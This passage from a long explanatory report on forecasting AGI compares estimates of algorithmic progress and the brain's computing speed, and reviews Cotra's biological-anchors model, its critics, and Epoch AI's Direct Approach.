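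A single capability number also leaves out differences in what models do well. Anthropic's Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images. A system's average score could keep rising while the system still lacked an ability that AGI requires.

The same study found that capability predicts time horizon fairly well (*R*² = 0.85), with each additional unit of capability multiplying the horizon by about 40. The 0.39 units gained from ten times more compute therefore make the horizon about 4.2 times longer. This multiplier ranges from 2.8 to 5.5 depending on which Llama family is used to estimate the effect of compute. This is probably the most useful available estimate of the effect of ten times more compute, but it rests on a dozen Llama models and mostly on benchmark questions rather than real jobs.

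### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress, the fall in the compute needed for a given performance, normally includes better training data as well as better code.

The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and measured how well they predicted text from Wikipedia and an older standard collection. It replaced *N* and *D* in the scaling law with "effective" quantities that grow exponentially with a model's release date, then fitted the growth rates to the data. The compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months, a fall of nearly threefold a year.

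The 2025 study used benchmark scores instead. It assumes that

**Capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b***

where *k* is the value of extra compute and *b* the quality of the methods. The Llama families gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which is worth e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six times more compute. The capability of leading models rose by 0.55 units a year in total, so the remaining 0.25 units correspond to growth in training compute of about 4.5-fold a year, close to direct estimates.

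The sixfold figure is very uncertain, with a range of 1-fold to 50-fold. Most of the uncertainty comes from *k*. Estimating *k* from the Llama 2 models gives fourfold progress a year, while estimating it from the Llama 3.1 models gives twentyfold. Compute seems to have helped the Llama 3.1 models less, so more of the general improvement is attributed to algorithms. Each family contains only four models, and Ho and colleagues could not say why Llama 3.1 was different.

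Scher (2025), in *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to match an already achieved level of capability falls. For each score on a benchmark index, Scher tracked the least compute any model had used to reach it so far. That amount fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of about 60-fold.

### Why the estimates differ

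| Estimate | What it compares | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models in controlled experiments, 2019–2025 | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known innovations, extrapolated to large models, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Prediction of text, 2012–2023 | 3× |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | 3.5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Leading models on 38 benchmarks | 6× |
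| Scher | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× |

Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is possible and can use distillation, which trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance with about 3% of its training compute. The 3% excludes the compute used to train the larger model, which had to exist first. Scher's estimates are therefore more useful for predicting how quickly AGI would spread than when the first one will arrive.

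These estimates are also uncertain. Each trend line is fitted to at most eight models, and the slopes range from twofold to 30,000-fold a year. One commenter objected that newer models are more likely to be tuned to the benchmarks, and that reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. Scher's own forecast for the following year was about 20-fold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold.

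Benchmark studies capture post-training improvements that a test of text prediction misses, which helps explain why the 2025 figure is higher than the 2024 one. Estimates also depend on the level of performance used as the target. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* points out that an easy target makes algorithms look unimportant, since early methods could reach it with a little more compute. If the target is hard, early methods might have needed an enormous amount of compute, so better algorithms look responsible for almost all the progress.

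In all the studies of existing models, the effects of compute and algorithms are hard to separate because both improved together. The 2024 study also assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Anson Ho, a lead author of both studies, accepts in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that this is false and that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Ho still guesses that the rate, including post-training, is about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. For forecasting the first AGI, threefold to sixfold a year is a reasonable central range, but the true figure could plausibly be well outside it.

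### Better data or better algorithms

*Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (Millidge, 2025) argued that much of what people call algorithmic progress is better training data. Patel and Han tested the idea by combining model designs from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public text collections from the same years, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run. Newer data reduced the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, compared with 3.7-fold for newer designs.

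The experiment probably overstates the importance of data for large models. Useless text hurts small models more because they have little room for it, while a large model can absorb almost everything. Newer model designs also make very large training runs possible, a benefit that a test on small models can't measure. And most of the gain from data came from choosing better pages from roughly the same web, which developers can't keep doing indefinitely.

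The falling cost of matching an old model provides another check. OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 forum post, suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, more efficient code 2.5× and data 8×. These factors are guesses, and the post's author claims no expertise in training language models. Excluding hardware, they multiply to 100-fold in seven years, or 1.9-fold a year. This is close to the results of the small-scale experiments and well below threefold a year.

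### Gains that appear only at large scale

Progress may look slower on small models because some improvements become more valuable as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues removed modern features from a small Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed. For most features, removal less than doubled the compute required.

The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolated to about 10²² FLOP, the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, the advantage was 352-fold. The move to the Chinchilla balance between parameters and text, which also matters more in larger runs, multiplied the gain by 3.7, and all the other changes together multiplied it by 2.6. The total gain was about 3,400-fold,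 and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain might be only 20-fold.

Genewein and colleagues attribute most algorithmic progress to many small improvements. Gundlach and colleagues have more direct evidence for language models, but they had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude from LSTMs with at most 20.5 million parameters. Researchers have also tuned large LSTMs far less than large Transformers, so the gap between the two architectures could be smaller than it looks.

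The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older model is used for comparison. A modern Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year as developers increase compute 4.1-fold a year, but its advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold. The 63% comes from using one old invention, the Transformer, at ever larger scale, so this part of algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

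Finding new algorithms may also take large experiments. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who worked on pre-training for GPT-4.5, said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." The reverse can happen too, and then researchers who test only small models will reject a good idea. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* turns this into a rule in which, over time,

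**Growth rate of algorithms = constant × growth rate of compute for experiments**

The growth rates of experiment compute and algorithmic progress are both measured on a logarithmic scale, for example in orders of magnitude per year. If compute for experiments grew at half its current rate, algorithmic progress would fall from 3.5-fold a year to 1.9-fold.

That rule is probably too strict. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that automated researchers could simply run experiments to test many improvements in data. Epoch AI also notes that AI systems improved over about a year in which training compute hardly grew. Better data explains this more easily than scale does. Slower growth in compute would slow algorithmic progress, though perhaps less than proportionally.

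### Whether hardware, money and algorithms multiply

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year, the product of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms. The first two factors can be multiplied safely because compute is spending times compute per dollar. Their product is 3.75, close to the fourfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues give for the largest training runs.

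The contribution of algorithms is harder to account for. Some improvements get counted twice, as when a new chip supports numbers with fewer bits and engineers work out how to train with them. The saving already appears in the chip's performance per dollar, so counting it again as algorithmic progress would exaggerate the total. Combining algorithmic improvements can also yield less than the product of their separate gains. Gundlach and colleagues expected a 21.7-fold gain from multiplying the individual improvements they tested, but measured a 7.9-fold gain from using them all together. In Patel and Han's experiment, multiplying the separate gains from data and design gives 44-fold, but changing both gave about 15-fold.

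The largest problem is that the gains from better algorithms depend on compute. This matters a lot when growth in compute changes, but little while compute keeps growing as before, because the measured rate of algorithmic progress already includes compute's contribution. The table shows yearly growth in effective compute under three assumptions. The middle row uses the LSTM comparison, in which the Transformer's advantage rises about 2.2-fold for every tenfold increase in compute, and treats the rest of the threefold progress as independent of compute.

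| Algorithmic progress | Investment grows 2.5× a year | Investment stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of compute | 11× | 4.5× |
| Partly dependent on compute | 11× | 3.3× |
| Fully dependent on compute | 11× | 2.1× |

Multiplying the factors is therefore a reasonable way to describe the recent past. But if investment levels off, a forecast made this way could overstate progress so much that the actual wait would be twice as long as forecast.

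AI systems that do AI research could speed up algorithmic progress without more hardware. This would become self-sustaining if doubling total research effort more than doubled efficiency, because each round of progress would then produce a larger one. Published estimates fall on both sides of that threshold, and most of them ignore gains that need larger training runs. Ho thinks this acceleration probably won't happen but gives about a 15% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress in a single year.

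### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Reasoning models learn from their successful attempts at tasks through a form of post-training called reinforcement learning. They write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer.

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement came from post-training alone. If this is right, the capability scores in the 2025 benchmark study show how much post-training achieved.

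| Model | Capability | Gain over GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.77 | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 0.32 |
| o1 (high) | 2.28 | 0.51 |
| o3 (high) | 2.51 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2.65 | 0.88 |

With unchanged methods, a gain of 0.88 units would have taken about 190 times more training compute, or from 80 to 1,500 times depending on the Llama family. GPT-4.5, which relied on a larger pre-training run, gained much less. The gain for o1 is equivalent to about 20 times more compute. Epoch AI separately estimates the gain for early reasoning models at roughly 10 times more compute on science and mathematics questions. Answers in these subjects are easy to check, so the benefit for other work may be smaller. "High" also means the models were allowed to reason at length, which costs more per question.

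The philosopher Toby Ord argues that returns are diminishing. On a set of hard mathematics problems, a reasoning model's score rises by the same amount each time the number of tokens it writes is multiplied by a given factor. The base model's score is only slightly below this trend. This suggests that much of the improvement comes from longer answers, with reinforcement learning adding little to what each token achieves. This matters because developers pay for training once but pay for longer answers with every question.

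Epoch AI's figures support a more favourable view. Leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 a year afterwards. This acceleration should be treated with some caution, because the method gave false positives in 38% of simulated cases with no acceleration, and the change came several months before the first reasoning models. Pre-training also requires exponentially more compute for steady improvement, so that pattern is not new.

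Falling prices have so far made longer answers affordable. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Better algorithms contributed about threefold a year, an estimate based on open models that excludes the effect of cheaper hardware. At these rates, an answer ten times longer costs what the original did 12 to 17 months earlier. But the total cost of running the benchmarks stayed flat or rose, because developers spent the savings on larger models and longer reasoning.

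Ord's argument is stronger for the future than for the past. Increasing reinforcement learning adds little to total training compute only while it makes up a small share of that total. Once it makes up half, a tenfold increase multiplies the compute for the whole run by 5.5. An attempt at a mathematics problem can also run to thousands of tokens and produce only one training signal, whether the answer was right, whereas pre-training provides a signal at every token. Another gain as large as the one from GPT-4o to GPT-5 would therefore need much more total compute, or methods that let models learn more from each attempt.

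## How much computation human-level AI might need

Running a system that thinks as fast as a person probably takes about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which a single modern AI chip can deliver. The compute needed to train such a system is far less certain. Estimates based on biology range from about 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, and estimates based on scaling laws vary almost as widely.

### The speed of a brain

The roboticist Hans Moravec made the best-known early estimate in a 1998 article, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started with the retina, because programmers had already written software that does similar work. The retina detects edges and motion in about a million small regions of an image, roughly ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so the retina's work takes

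**10⁶ regions × 10 detections per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second**

The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, so Moravec estimates 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain. Scaling by size is the weakest step in his estimate. The brain has fewer than a thousand times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neuron count would give only about 10¹². Scaling by size is still defensible, because much of the brain's extra volume consists of connections between neurons, which also do some of the computing.

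In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing speed from the connections between its neurons. He multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. He later used the rounder figure of 10¹⁶.

In 2020 Joseph Carlsmith compared four methods in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy.

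- **Mechanisms.** The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses (connections between neurons), and each carries a signal somewhere between once every ten seconds and once a second. If reproducing the effect of a signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the brain needs 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.
- **Functions.** This is Moravec's approach. It compares part of the brain with a program that does the same job, then scales up. Carlsmith also used neural networks that recognise images, which he compared with the visual cortex.
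- **Physical limits.** The brain runs on about 20 watts. At body temperature, Landauer's minimum is 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erased bit, so the brain can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.
- **Communication.** This method compares the flow of information inside the brain with the flow inside computers of known speed. It is the least developed of the four.

Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to match the brain, given the right software. He put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ FLOP/s below 10%. His figures also show why Kurzweil's estimate is fairly high. Both men start from a similar number of connections, but Kurzweil assumes 200 calculations a second for each one, and real synapses carry signals hundreds of times less often than that. Kurzweil's total is right only if each signal takes hundreds of calculations to reproduce.

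### What a chip as fast as a brain can do

The table compares these estimates with the H100's 16-bit peak of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. (Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations are not exactly FLOP, but the difference is small next to the uncertainty.)

| Estimate | Operations per second | H100s at peak speed |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, low end for mechanisms | 10¹³ | 0.01 |
| Moravec | 10¹⁴ | 0.1 |
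| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | 1 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 |
| Carlsmith, high end for mechanisms | 10¹⁷ | 100 |
| Carlsmith, very probably enough | 10²¹ | 1 million |

Colossus 2 has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s, which exceeds even the last row. Speed is no longer an obstacle to running a brain-like system, though running one would be very expensive at the higher estimates.

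Memory is a bigger problem. If each synapse corresponds to one parameter, and each parameter takes one byte, a brain-sized network needs 100 to 1,000 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the network would take about 1,250 to 12,500 of them. The comparison between synapses and parameters is loose, but no looser than the one between signals and FLOP.

Human-level AI needs the right program as well as a fast enough computer. IBM's Roadrunner supercomputer reached 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 2008, but nobody knew what program would make it think like a person. A forecast based only on the brain's speed leaves out the computation needed to train such a program, which is greater than the computation needed to run it.

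According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, both predicted that it would arrive in the late 2020s.

Moravec's first date was wrong, although the hardware arrived when he expected. His 1998 article predicted that cheap machines would match the brain in the 2020s, and by his measure they have. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for games that cost about $1,600 in 2022, does roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second. Kurzweil was too optimistic about hardware. In 1999 he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second by 2019, but a graphics card at about that price was over a thousand times slower on ordinary 32-bit numbers. Kurzweil's and Legg's dates for AGI could still prove right, but that would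 be weak evidence for the method, since many systems passed the brain's estimated speed years earlier without becoming AGI.

### From the brain's speed to a training run

According to *Biological Anchors* (2022), a long review by the blogger Scott Alexander, Open Philanthropy asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra to work out when human-level AI would arrive. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Cotra shifted the question from how much computation it takes to run a brain-like system to how much it takes to train one. Her forecast is for transformative AI (TAI), which has a different threshold from AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* gives her definition of TAI as AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution.

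Most of her estimates use the same formula:

**Training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per example × number of examples**

A subjective second is the time a system takes to process as much data as a person handles in a second, which for text is three or four words. Cotra estimated the brain's computation at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times as much per subjective second, because human designs tend to be less efficient than nature's. She inferred that the model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters from the ratio of compute to parameters in existing networks. Larger networks need more training examples, though in her formula the number of examples grows a little more slowly than the number of parameters.

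Cotra was most uncertain about the length of a training example, which she called the effective horizon length. This is how much data it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. A model that predicts the next word gets this feedback immediately, but for a model learning to run a long research project, it might take months. Cotra considered anything from one subjective second to several years plausible.

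In the middle of that range, an example lasts about nine hours, or 3 × 10⁴ seconds. Her result implies about 10¹⁴ examples, so training would take 10¹⁶ × 3 × 10⁴ × 10¹⁴ = 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, which is 60 million times the compute used to train Grok 4.

She made three versions of this calculation, with short, medium and long horizons, and added three other comparisons with biology. The table shows the weight she gave each one and Epoch AI's figure for its median. All the medians assume 2020 algorithms.

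| Anchor | What it assumes | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a person's learning from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Examples of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Examples of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Examples of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
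| Evolution | Training repeats the work of all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor predicts | – | 10% |

The **lifetime** estimate starts from the computation a brain does by age 32, which is 10²⁴ FLOP if it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a billion seconds. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because AI systems learn far less from each example than people do. She estimated that GPT-3 had read as much text as a person could in 100 lifetimes, and that AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the game StarCraft II, had practised for 10,000 lifetimes. She then ruled out anything below the 10²³ FLOP used for AlphaStar and reduced the probability of anything up to 10²⁷, because companies could already afford runs of roughly that size and would have trained a transformative model if so little compute were enough.

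The genome anchor allows only 7.5 × 10⁸ parameters, because the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, but it assumes very long training examples. Cotra doubted that researchers could soon design a network that small. She kept the anchor mainly as a guess at how many long examples a larger network would need.

Cotra's **evolution** estimate multiplies the time since the first neurons, about 10¹⁶ seconds, by the computation done per second in all animal brains. She assumed that the average ancestor was about as capable as a nematode, a tiny worm, which she estimated at 10,000 FLOP/s. With 10²¹ of these ancestors alive at once, the total is 10²⁵ FLOP/s, or 10⁴¹ FLOP over the whole period.

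*Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* reports a median of about 10³⁵ FLOP for the combined distribution. The median is near the medium-horizon anchor because the anchors requiring less compute have 35% of the weight and the possibilities requiring more have another 35%. With those weights, removing both extremes would not change the median much.

### How the model reached 2050

To turn the requirement into a date, Cotra projected how much compute the largest developer could afford. She assumed that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen a millionfold. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1% of the output of the world's largest economy. Better algorithms would halve the requirement every two to three years, up to a total reduction that ranged from 100-fold for the anchors that required the least compute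 to much more for the evolution anchor.

A simplified version with a single requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP shows how these assumptions combine. It starts from AlphaStar's cost of about $1 million for 10²³ FLOP, or 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. It assumes that better algorithms halve the requirement every 2.5 years, up to a 1,000-fold reduction, which is what Cotra chose for the genome anchor.

| | 2025 | 2050 |
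|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁰ |
| Spending on the largest run | $1 billion | $500 billion |
| Training compute | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10³² |
| Gain from algorithms since 2020 | 4× | 1,000× |
| Effective compute (2020 algorithms) | 2 × 10²⁷ | 2 × 10³⁵ |

Effective compute passes 10³⁵ in about 2048. Cotra's full model, which uses a distribution for each anchor, gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision.

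A training run the size of GPT-3's would have cost about $3 million at AlphaStar's price for compute. From that starting point to 2050, higher spending adds 5.2 orders of magnitude of effective compute, better chips add 3.6 and better algorithms add 3. Spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and after that nearly all growth has to come from chips and algorithms.

Hardware of the present kind couldn't meet the median requirement of 10³⁵ FLOP without better algorithms. Even on chips at the energy limit that Ho and colleagues estimated, about 200 times more efficient than the H100, performing that much computation in a year would take about 11 terawatts. That is roughly three times the world's average electricity consumption. The 2050 run in the table needs 2 × 10³² FLOP, or about 22 gigawatts for a year on the same chips, so better hardware of the present kind could make that run possible.

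In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) restated her 2020 result as a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2036 and a median of about 2050, then moved the median to about 2040. She had adopted a more specific and somewhat lower bar for transformative AI. She also thought it more likely that training on short examples would be enough, which favours an anchor that requires less compute. She had previously underestimated compute per dollar. She now also allowed for feedback, since early AI products would attract investment and help with research.

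She says most of these changes came from further thought and discussion rather than from events. The model's estimate can shift by ten years on the same evidence, so it depends heavily on its author's judgement.

### Whether biology can date AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the risks of advanced AI, rejected this approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount in one is no guide to the amount needed in the other. As an analogy, he noted that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would use that figure to predict when AGI will arrive. He also argued that the compute required depends on what designers know. They might need very little if they understood intelligence well, but no amount would be enough without a workable method.

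Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than Cotra did. He thought that if existing methods wouldn't produce AGI until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better method before then.

Cotra argues that once developers can afford one known route to transformative AI, someone will plausibly take it or a cheaper one, so the estimate is useful even if the method changes. Epoch AI likewise describes the date as a "soft upper bound", because training one enormous model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI.

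An upper bound on the computation AGI requires gives a latest plausible date for its arrival. That is a good argument against the view that AGI is centuries away, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's complaint that Cotra's date was too late, and it can't justify a probability as low as 8% before 2030. Cotra had separate reasons for keeping the early probabilities low. She thought her model exaggerated them because it left out bottlenecks such as regulation.

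The bound may also be too low, because simulating the environment in which animals evolved takes compute too. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises this point. One participant suggested allowing a graphics card for every human-sized animal, or about 10 billion cards at 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s each. That would add 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, half of Cotra's 10²⁵ FLOP/s for brains, and the participant thought shortcuts could reduce the compute needed a millionfold. The total depends on how realistic the environment has to be, which nobody knows.

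Other critics objected to the way Cotra combined the anchors. In a 2020 review, introduced in *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*, David Roodman mainly criticized the report's "ecumenical" approach. A weighted mixture treats the anchors as rival hypotheses and spreads the probability across them. Combining two independent measurements of the same quantity should instead narrow the range, with more weight on the more precise one. The mixture is the better choice here because the anchors contradict each other, but its result depends on the weights, and Cotra acknowledged that hers were partly intuitive.

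*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, a 2026 essay, argues that averaging estimates doesn't make them reliable if the method behind them doesn't work. Small errors in a rough calculation partly cancel, so if five numbers multiplied together are each off by a factor of about two, the product is typically off by a factor of less than five. But if one of the numbers has no connection to the real answer, neither does the product. The essay treats the use of nematodes in the estimate as a warning sign, since how much computing individual worms did has no obvious bearing on how hard it is to design a mind.

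The worms have little effect on the median, so the complaint about them matters mostly for the late tail of the forecast. Criticism of the medium-horizon anchor matters more, because the median falls there. That anchor depends on the brain's speed, the ratio of compute to parameters in 2020 networks, and an uncertain horizon length. The horizon length alone ranges from one second to 32 years, or nine orders of magnitude.

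In *Open Thread 422*, Alexander relays a narrower but possibly more damaging criticism from David Schneider-Joseph. Cotra compared AI with the brain partly by looking at how other technologies compare with their biological counterparts, such as dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Schneider-Joseph argues that most of these comparisons would have given nearly the same answer 20 years earlier or later. They therefore cannot show how good algorithms were in 2020, the year from which Cotra counted all later progress. If algorithms improve threefold a year, starting the count five years too early or too late shifts the estimated compute requirement by 2.4 orders of magnitude.

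### Which inputs proved wrong

Alexander returned to the model in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He credits Cotra with expecting progress to come from more compute, and with nearly correct assumptions about spending and chip prices. The simplified calculation supports this, giving 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the largest run of 2025, close to Epoch AI's estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4. However, two errors partly cancelled. Grok 4 cost about $500 million, half the $1 billion the calculation assumes, but each dollar bought about 2.5 times as much compute as assumed.

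The main problem was Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%, or threefold. Her main source was a 2020 OpenAI study of image recognition, which found that by 2019 researchers could match AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less compute, so the compute required had halved every 16 months. She assumed a longer halving time of two to three years for transformative AI, because researchers could not yet aim at it directly, as they had with the image recognition benchmark. She also wrote that she had spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the model.

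Alexander's explanation is that AlexNet's performance was an easy target, and easy targets make better algorithms look less important. Epoch AI's work on algorithmic progress supports this.

He then claims that correcting this number alone would have brought the forecast very close to current expectations, but the simplified calculation suggests that two corrections are needed.

| Assumptions | Year effective compute reaches 10³⁵ FLOP |
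|---|---|
| Cotra's, as above | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, with the 1,000-fold ceiling | 2048 |
| Algorithms improve threefold a year, without a ceiling | 2033 |
| Effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from 2025, without a ceiling | 2031 |

Under Cotra's limit on the total gain from better algorithms, faster progress only means that algorithms stop improving in 2026 instead of 2045, and the forecast date for AGI stays the same. The limit therefore mattered as much as her yearly rate of progress. A forecaster would have had to assume faster progress and also drop the limit to predict AGI in the early 2030s.

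The last row uses the total growth rate that Alexander takes from Epoch AI's data. He writes that Cotra had expected 3.6-fold growth, but he also gives 3.6 as the actual growth in physical compute, so the figure he attributes to Cotra looks like a slip. Her assumptions after 2025 multiply to about 2.5-fold growth. *Takeoff speeds update* (Crox, 2025) gives the same figure as the original rate in a related 2023 model by Tom Davidson.

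Crox's work is Alexander's main evidence that corrected inputs give a date near 2030. Davidson's model originally predicted full automation of the economy in about 2040, and accounting for faster growth in compute and algorithms moved this only to late 2034. Crox also assumed that AI systems of 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research, which cut the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² effective FLOP and brought the date near 2030. He concedes that the 2.5% is hard to ground in data, so much of the shift comes from a guess about the requirement.

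The comparison has two other weaknesses. The threefold rate is an estimate, and other estimates range from 1.6-fold to 60-fold. At 1.6-fold, the third row of the table would give about 2040. More importantly, AGI has not arrived, so when Alexander calls Cotra's date twenty years too late, he is comparing it with what people now expect, and those expectations come partly from the same trends.

If algorithms have improved threefold a year since 2020, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is ten times the median for the lifetime anchor, yet the resulting model was not transformative. The lifetime anchor now looks very unlikely, unless something other than compute is missing.

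Alexander also rules out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. This confuses two kinds of horizon. Cotra's horizon is the length of the examples a system learns from, while METR, the testing organisation Alexander cites, measures the length of the tasks a system can complete. Developers train language models largely to predict the next word, yet the models can do work that takes people hours. If anything, this makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible, because long training examples have proved less necessary than Cotra assumed in her medium- and long-horizon anchors.

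Yudkowsky had predicted that a new method would overturn the calculation. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* says that reasoning models have done so, because AI systems now improve by spending more compute on each answer, which Cotra did not model. Alexander thinks the change is too small to matter over twelve orders of magnitude. By the estimate from benchmark scores, the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 was equivalent to using about 190 times more training compute, or 2.3 orders of magnitude. That is several years of progress on Cotra's assumptions, so it is not negligible, but it is far from enough to make counting compute pointless.

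The blogger Nostalgebraist complained that Cotra's model was little more than an assumption that Moore's law would continue, but on Cotra's figures, better chips account for less than a third of the growth in effective compute up to 2050. Nostalgebraist also noted in passing that the forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image recognition, which, as Alexander points out, is the more useful criticism.

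### A requirement from scaling laws

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, which Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published in 2023, estimates how much compute a language model needs to write long texts that are indistinguishable from a person's. It does not rely on comparisons with the brain. They argue that if a model can write a whole scientific paper that an expert cannot tell from a human scientist's, it can probably do the thinking behind the paper too. They treat the result as an upper bound because a system can do useful work without imitating people perfectly.

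The method uses the reducible loss, which is also the average amount of evidence per token by which a perfect judge could tell the model's text from human text. A judge who wants odds of 10 to 1 needs ln 10, or 2.3 units of evidence, so

**Tokens needed to spot the model = 2.3 ÷ reducible loss**

DeepMind's fitted scaling law gives a reducible loss of 0.25 for Chinchilla, which took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP to train. At that loss, a perfect judge could tell its writing from human writing after nine tokens. A model would need a reducible loss about 1,100 times lower to stay undetected for 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a paper.

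Human judges are much worse than this, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide by a factor that represents how much more text a person needs. The table shows an example calculation using DeepMind's exponent of 0.154.

| Text a human needs, compared with a perfect judge | Training compute required |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 3 × 10⁴³ FLOP |
| 10 times as much | 10³⁷ FLOP |
| 100 times as much | 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP |

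A tenfold change in the judge's ability changes the estimate of the computation needed by 6.5 orders of magnitude, or by almost 11 with the lower exponent that Gundlach and colleagues measured. Nobody has measured this ability well for experts reading long technical texts, so a forecast that depends on it is weakly supported.

In the last row, the reducible loss has to fall to 0.023, so the calculation also requires knowing the scaling law's irreducible loss to about that accuracy. DeepMind estimated it at 1.69, but Epoch AI researchers got 1.82 when they refitted the same data in 2024. The difference, 0.13, is more than five times the reducible loss that the model is supposed to reach.

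The central assumption, that a model that imitates well enough is competent, is more reasonable, but it has become less relevant. Reinforcement learning lets models improve without copying anyone, so the true requirement could be much lower than the bound. But a system might write a perfect paper and still be unable to remember last week's experiments, so passing the test might not be enough for AGI.

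Cotra's medium-horizon estimate of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP lies between the last two rows of the table. This agreement only weakly supports either method, because a range this wide would include almost any estimate.

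## From compute trends to dates for AGI

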